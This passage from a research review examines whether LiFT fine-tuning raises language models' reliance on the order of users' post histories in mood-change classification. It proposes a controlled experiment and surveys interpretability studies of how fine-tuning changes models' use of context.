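$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 37.4$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 3,740 posts carry about as much information as 800 independent posts. Ali and colleagues' tests of the main scores resample individual posts, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Resampling whole users, and keeping all four scores for each user together, would correct this. The effect on the patching sample should be small if its 150 posts are spread evenly over the 100 users, but the paper doesn't report how they are distributed.

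Resampling can also fail when there are few independent units. For Canedo's 12 four-step questions, the resampled interval for the benefit of the facts was .003 to .32, which just excludes zero, but a permutation test, which is more reliable for so few questions, gave a p-value of .109.

Testing many layers also raises the risk of a false positive. If a researcher tested 32 layers independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the true risk is lower, but the largest of many differences will still tend to overstate the effect. Ali and colleagues correct for multiple tests in their task scores but report no significance test for the peaks at layers 6 and 12. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on half of the users and measuring the effect on the other half. Another method is to reverse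 the sign of the difference for a random selection of users, record the largest difference at any layer and repeat this thousands of times. The real peak is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds at least 95% of those maxima.

Results can also depend on which shuffle is used. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) shuffled customers' histories of video-game purchases for a recommender based on a language model. The recommender's average score stayed close to its score with the true histories, but its scores varied much more across shuffles than those of two networks designed for sequences. The true order did not always give the best result. A model can therefore be sensitive to the order of a history in the prompt without benefiting from the true order, so a study should report both the average and the spread of scores across shuffles.

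### A decisive comparison

A decisive experiment would use OLMo-7B, because the claim about LiFT depends on it, and OLMo-1B, because its scores on TalkLife are similar before and after LiFT. It would compare each starting model with versions trained by ordinary fine-tuning and by full LiFT, each on true and on shuffled histories. Five training runs for each of these four conditions would show how much the results vary.

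Ali and colleagues estimate that one run takes 100 to 200 GPU hours for OLMo-7B and 30 to 80 for OLMo-1B. At those rates, the 40 runs would take 2,600 to 5,600 GPU hours, a little under twice what they report for their whole study.

The test uses every post by the 100 test users that has at least three earlier posts, or about 3,400 posts. The histories contain no mood labels, in training or testing, so that a model cannot succeed by copying the previous one. The researcher fixes which posts fit in the prompt before any shuffling, then runs every model on the same versions of each history:

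| History in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| True history | Baseline |
| Older posts shuffled, latest earlier post left in place | Order reliance, the main test |
| All earlier posts shuffled | Comparison with LiFT's patching experiment |
| Another user's history of similar length | History reliance |
| No history, with the same instructions | A second measure of history reliance |

When the researcher reorders the posts, the dates, indices and LiFT's added position signals stay in place. The researcher repeats the main test with these moving along with the posts, to check whether the result depends on that choice. The researcher also includes timelines written so that swapping two older posts changes the correct label. If a model is sensitive to order in these timelines but not in TalkLife, the likely reason is that order adds little to the TalkLife labels.

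For post $i$, with current text $c_i$, history $H_i$ and correct label $y_i$, the main measure is

$$d_i = \log q(y_i \mid c_i, H_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q(y_i \mid c_i, \pi_k H_i)$$

where $q$ is the probability of the label among the three permitted ones, after temperature scaling. The researcher averages $d_i$ within each class and then over the three classes, so that rare changes count as much as common posts. Subtracting one model's average from another's gives $\Delta$. Confidence intervals come from resampling both users and training runs.

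Before looking at the results, the researcher also sets the smallest increase that would matter. A reasonable choice is a tenth of the fine-tuned model's history reliance, measured on the same scale. The possible results then mean the following.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| LiFT on true histories shows a meaningful increase over the starting model and over both versions trained on shuffled histories, and scores better than they do on true histories | Training on the true order increased a useful reliance on order, which confirms the claim |
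| Ordinary fine-tuning on true histories shows the same increase | Training on ordered timelines is enough, without LiFT's special components |
| The versions trained on shuffled histories show the same increase | The increase comes from something other than the true order, such as the answer format |
| History reliance rises but order reliance does not | The model makes more use of what the earlier posts say, but not of their order |
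| The whole confidence interval for LiFT's increase over the starting model lies below the smallest increase that matters | The claim is false for this model and dataset |
| That interval includes both zero and a meaningful increase | The experiment is too small to decide |

The next step after the main test would be to run the probes, attention measurements and patching on all five kinds of model, choosing layers on half of the users and testing them on the other half. If the main test found an increase, these methods could help locate the layers responsible for it.

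## What is known about how fine-tuning changes the use of context

Even if the experiment above showed that LiFT makes a model rely more on order, it would not show what changed inside the model. Several studies have looked for such changes in simpler settings, mostly where a model must choose between a statement in the prompt and a fact it learned in training.

### What a mechanism claim adds

A reliance claim is that changing the history changes the model's label. To make a mechanism claim, one must also identify the variable the model takes from the history, the components that carry it, and what training changed in them. In a mood timeline, the variable could be the mood of the previous post, and the components could be a few attention heads that move it to the position where the model answers.

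Suppose these heads add $g \cdot m$ to the logit for "switch", where $m$ is their estimate of the earlier mood and $g$ is how strongly that estimate affects the answer. Fine-tuning could make $m$ more accurate, increase $g$, or move this computation to other heads. All three changes could raise history reliance by the same amount, but probing and removing heads could distinguish them. The earlier mood would become easier to decode from the heads' output if $m$ became more accurate, but not if only $g$ increased. If the computation moved to other heads, removing the original ones would no longer reduce history reliance.

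Ali and colleagues claim that LiFT increases reliance on history, and also that it shifts label information towards the history's hidden states.

### False statements before and after instruction tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models, which have had only next-token training, with their instruction-tuned versions. The models have 3 to 4 billion parameters. The paper examines the attention heads that determine whether a model relies on the prompt or its memory, and asks whether instruction tuning shifts this role to new heads (rewiring) or changes the influence of the existing ones (gating). The comparison covers an earlier stage of training than LiFT, which starts from instruction-tuned models.

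Pandere and colleagues measured how often a model completed a sentence with a false answer given in its prompt. A typical prompt contained the false sentence "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", then the same sentence without its last word. In a second version, the false statement came in a coherent passage with invented supporting details. The prompts covered 764 facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about athletes. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model gave the false answer.

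| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | .675 | .263 | .983 | .954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | .645 | .220 | 1.000 | .878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | .870 | .369 | .997 | .992 |

Instruction tuning made all three models much less likely to follow a single false sentence. When the falsehood came in a passage, the rates for Llama and Gemma barely changed, and Qwen's fell by 0.12. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to follow short, unsupported claims but leaves them susceptible to a well-written falsehood.

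However, the two versions differ in more than style. The passage repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question, and repetition alone might make a model more likely to give that answer. The short prompt can also lead to copying, because a base model tends to complete a repeated sentence the same way as the first time. Some of the drop after tuning might therefore come from weaker copying rather than greater doubt about the claim.

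To find the heads involved, Pandere and colleagues estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the false and the true answer. They then compared the most important heads before and after tuning, using the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either list:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For the one-sentence prompts, the top-ten lists shared eight or nine heads in every family, while two random lists would rarely share more than one. Two lists of ten that share nine heads have an overlap of 9/11, or .82. A separate analysis classified heads by whether they favoured the prompt or memory, and found overlaps of .74 for Llama, .60 for Qwen and .82 for Gemma. Only two or three heads per family switched from one group to the other.

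The evidence about the connections between heads is weaker. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap was .61 for Llama, .39 for Qwen and .54 for Gemma. The overlap depends on how many connections are included. It was .67 in all three families for the top 10 and .35 to .47 for the top 1,000.

### Removing the heads that follow the prompt

Heads can appear important without affecting the answer, so Pandere and colleagues also intervened on the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer. They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes the information specific to each prompt. As a control, they did the same to ten random sets of five other heads from the upper half of the network. The relative losses in the table are calculated from the published figures.

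| Model | Following the false sentence | Change without the five heads | Relative loss | Average change without five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | .675 | −.31 | 46% | .00 |
| Llama, tuned | .263 | −.10 | 38% | −.01 |
| Qwen, base | .645 | −.41 | 64% | −.03 |
| Qwen, tuned | .220 | −.12 | 55% | +.02 |
| Gemma, base | .870 | −.83 | 95% | .00 |
| Gemma, tuned | .369 | −.34 | 92% | .00 |

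In all six models, the selected heads had a larger effect than any of the random sets, which is good evidence that the selected heads help the model follow the prompt. Removing the five heads that most favoured memory made the models follow the false sentence more often, by .04 to .25. This effect was larger than that of any random set in Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama.

Pandere and colleagues attribute the smaller absolute losses after tuning to a floor effect, because a model that follows the false sentence on 22% of prompts cannot lose more than .22. The relative losses are nearly as large after tuning as before, which supports this explanation over the heads having become less important. In the LiFT comparison, the floor effect instead limits the losses before fine-tuning.

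These results show that largely the same heads matter before and after tuning, but they are less clear about what changed. On a scale from −1 (favours memory) to +1 (favours the prompt), the heads' average position moved by less than .05, while the rate of following the false sentence fell by .41 to .50. The drop could come from a change in the strength of the heads, in the information that reaches them, or in what later layers do with their output. Inserting the base model's head outputs into the tuned model would help separate these possibilities, but Pandere and colleagues leave patching between models to future work.

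### A direction that switches between prompt and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to use or ignore information in the prompt, depending on an instruction. A prompt might state that the capital of France is London and ask for the capital. The correct answer is "London" if the model is told to use this claim and "Paris" if it is told to ignore it. The model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly under both instructions.

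Researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, then patched attention outputs between prompts with opposite instructions. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer taken from the prompt became probable only after layer 24, so the middle layers seemed to carry the choice of source, and later layers the answer itself.

They then looked for a single direction $u$ in the hidden state at layer 16 that carried this choice. They trained $u$ so that exchanging the component along it between two prompts would also exchange their answers. To use it as a control, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand:

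$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the last token, $u$ has length 1, and $c$ is 6 for following the prompt and −6 for ignoring it. The fine-tuned model answered 83% of the questions correctly in this way, compared with 95% when given the written instructions.

The same direction also worked in models without that fine-tuning. In the original instruction-tuned Llama, setting it by hand gave 73%, far more than written instructions did. In the base model, it gave 0% with no examples in the prompt, which Minder and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of instruction training, but it worked well with ten examples.

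This suggests that the later layers of the original model could already retrieve either answer depending on the hidden state's position along $u$. If so, fine-tuning only had to teach the model to set that position according to the instruction. The direction also seems to play a part in normal runs, since models did the task better the further apart the two instructions placed their hidden states along it (correlation .908). This correlation would be unlikely if only an unnatural intervention could activate the pathway.

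A similar experiment could test whether LiFT adjusted something OLMo-7B already had. A researcher would find a direction in the fine-tuned model that controls how much its labels depend on the history, then set it in the starting model. If the starting model's labels then depended on the history in the same way, most of the mechanism would have been there before LiFT. This is less certain to work than it was with capitals, because Minder and colleagues found that their models did better when they could copy the answer directly from the prompt, and a change of mood usually has to be worked out from several posts.

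### Entity tracking

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), did patch between models. It examined how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. The prompt lists the contents of several labelled boxes and ends with a question about one of them. Prakash and colleagues identified four groups of attention heads that are mainly responsible for this tracking. The first three pass along information about where the relevant box appears in the list, and the fourth uses this to attend to the right object and retrieve it.

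They then tested the same set of heads, or circuit, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. "Circuit alone" is the accuracy of the circuit found in Llama-7B without the model's other heads.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing further | .66 | .66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | .67 | .65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | .82 | .73 |
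| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | .82 | .72 |

Random circuits scored 0.01 or less. The old circuit accounts for nearly 90% of the accuracy of the two arithmetic models, which also use some other components. To find out what had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and replaced head outputs in Llama-7B with those from the fine-tuned model. Replacing only the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object raised Llama-7B to the level of the fine-tuned models. Doing the same for the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably.

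Transferring a specific part of the computation between the two models also transferred the improvement. This is stronger evidence about what changed than a comparison of which heads matter. The method depends on the two models representing information in compatible ways, as they did here.

The circuit also resembles the hypothetical mood model in the discussion of patching, which stores the position of the gloomiest post and later retrieves it. The correct answer to a question about a box does not depend on the order of the list, yet the model uses positions to find it. Fine-tuning could strengthen such a lookup without making the model more reliant on the order of events. Inserting shuffled hidden states halfway through might then harm performance more than it did before fine-tuning, as happened in LiFT.

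### A thin layer over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used small transformers whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

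The fine-tuned model seems to have done much the same, since it performed well on strings that kept this relation and poorly on others. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's, and removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to report it. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. A higher learning rate could change the model more deeply, so this result does not hold for all fine-tuning.

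Models that write children's stories showed similar persistence. After one model was trained to stop including plot twists, 12% of its stories had one, the same share as for a model that had never seen twists in training. Both models were then trained to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the second.

A mood classifier could also learn a wrapper around an ability it already had. For example, LiFT's template might let it learn only to copy the previous post's label. If it did, its reliance on history would still rise.

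### When instruction tuning lowers the use of context

Fine-tuning can increase a model's use of context and then reduce it. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked three 7-billion-parameter models during instruction tuning, using prompts that contradicted what the models had learned earlier. Llama2-7B's accuracy at answering from a fictional passage rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually fell. On a task that asked it to end a famous saying with the wrong word, its accuracy rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Its scores on standard tests, including reading comprehension, kept improving after these declines began.

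The decline remained when Goyal and colleagues removed overlapping facts from the training data, so the models had not simply memorized facts that contradicted the test passages. It also remained when they trained only on examples that came with a context. In many of those examples, the model could already answer without the context.

They explain the rise and fall by which examples have the most influence at each stage. In standard training, an example pushes up the logit of its correct answer in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. Here are invented values for one example that requires the passage and one whose answer the model also knows from memory:

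| | $p$, passage needed | Push | $p$, answer already known | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | .10 | .90 | .60 | .40 |
| Later in training | .95 | .05 | .80 | .20 |

Early in fine-tuning, the first example has more influence and trains the model to use the passage. Later, the second has four times as much influence as the first, and the model can improve on it by relying more on memory. Goyal and colleagues derive this pattern mathematically for a one-layer transformer. In Llama, attention to the context also rose and then fell, but they make no causal claim about that change.

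A comparison like LiFT's, which measures the model only before and after training, would not detect history reliance that rose during training and then returned to its old level. Measuring history and order reliance at several points during training would reveal this change.

### Ability and format

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could find one sentence in a long, unrelated text. Most of the eight instruction-tuned models did worse than their base versions when the prompt used a chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the model. Without the template, the errors largely disappeared. For instance, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model found 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it.

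The tuned models had therefore kept the ability to retrieve the sentence but used it less reliably with the chat template. Their attention to the user's text was also lower with the template. When Wang and colleagues manually increased that attention, the same Llama model's score rose to 93.8%, recovering nearly half of the loss. The same change slightly lowered the score on a reading task that required arithmetic.

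Pandere and colleagues used no chat template, yet their tuned models still followed false sentences much less often. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Finding a sentence requires only retrieval, but a false statement also conflicts with what the model learned in training, so the model can retrieve the statement and still answer from memory.

LiFT adds its own markers around the history and the current post. Its models may have learned to use the history only when those markers are present, so a fine-tuned model could behave differently on the same posts in plain text. Testing both formats would show whether a change in how much the model relies on history depends on the prompt format used in training.

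### Training that supplies the context

Other training methods increase the use of context. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) introduces a method of the same name, which places a relevant passage before each answer but trains the model only on the answer's tokens. Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, this raised accuracy on questions whose passages conflict with memorized facts from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2, from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1, and from 58.2% to 71.0% for Qwen 2.5. The average gain over 11 datasets was 5.5 points.

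Without a passage, the models did about as well as ordinary instruction-tuned ones or worse. When models were also trained to predict the passage's own tokens, they remembered more but used passages less, probably because predicting a passage word by word encourages a model to memorize it. LiFT's next-token loss also excludes the history, which may avoid this problem, although memorizing one user's posts would help little in labelling another's.

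Training can also act on attention directly. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a probe to detect sentences that conflict with the model's existing knowledge and marks them in the prompt. It then fine-tunes the model with an additional loss that falls as attention to those sentences rises. On questions with several conflicting facts, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 22.5% to 87.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 50.2% to 89.7% for Qwen3-8B. These gains come from the whole method, which also removes irrelevant sentences, so they do not measure the effect of the attention loss alone.

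### What the training data reward

These opposite results make sense if fine-tuning increases the use of context when it helps predict the training answers, and reduces it when something else predicts them as well or better. Wang and colleagues used attention as a rough guide to estimate how many instructions in three popular training sets depend on the user's text. At their chosen threshold, the shares were 10%, 18% and 23%. They then added a special token to those instructions so that a model could learn when the user's text mattered. For Llama-2-7B trained on the first set, adding the token raised the share of keywords the model found from 34% to 70%, but the model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. In most other cases, the gains were smaller.

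Increasing the conflict between training passages and a model's existing knowledge does not always improve results. Goyal and colleagues found that adding examples with false facts helped only on similar kinds of tasks. In *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision*, models trained on passages that mostly agreed with their existing knowledge averaged 59.2% accuracy on questions with supplied passages across the 11 datasets, compared with 53.6% for passages that contradicted it and 49.1% for passages about invented things. These averages may reflect other skills as well as a tendency to follow the text.

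In mood timelines, a clear current post, like memory in these studies, gives the model another way to get the label right, so the model learns little about the history from examples with such posts. The older models' scores suggest that this is often the case on TalkLife. By the reasoning of Goyal and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on these data might first increase the model's reliance on history and later reduce it. LiFT's history loss might counter this decline, though it does not act directly on the model's written answer.

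### From single facts to a sequence of events

These findings apply to LiFT only indirectly, because the conflict studies compare reliance on context with reliance on memory. A model labelling a mood timeline has probably never read about the user before, so its main alternatives to the history are the current post and how common each label is. The current post is also part of the prompt, so fine-tuning could make a model rely more on its prompt as a whole without making it rely more on the history.

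The second step is from using content to using order. Most of these studies test single facts in fairly short prompts, and none tests whether changing the order of events changes the answer. The shopping study described earlier comes closer. The only Llama system in it that clearly relied on order was the one whose training objectives rewarded doing so. This fits the same explanation, that a model is unlikely to learn to use order unless order helps with the training task.

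A researcher could estimate how often order helps on TalkLife by training three otherwise identical classifiers, one on the current post alone, one with a shuffled history and one with the true history. The best candidates for teaching order are posts from unseen users that only the third classifier labels correctly over several training runs. If such posts are rare, LiFT's training data contain little that would teach a model to use order. If they are common, the researcher could look for the mechanism by inserting the fine-tuned model's head outputs into the starting model and checking whether the starting model then labels these posts more accurately.
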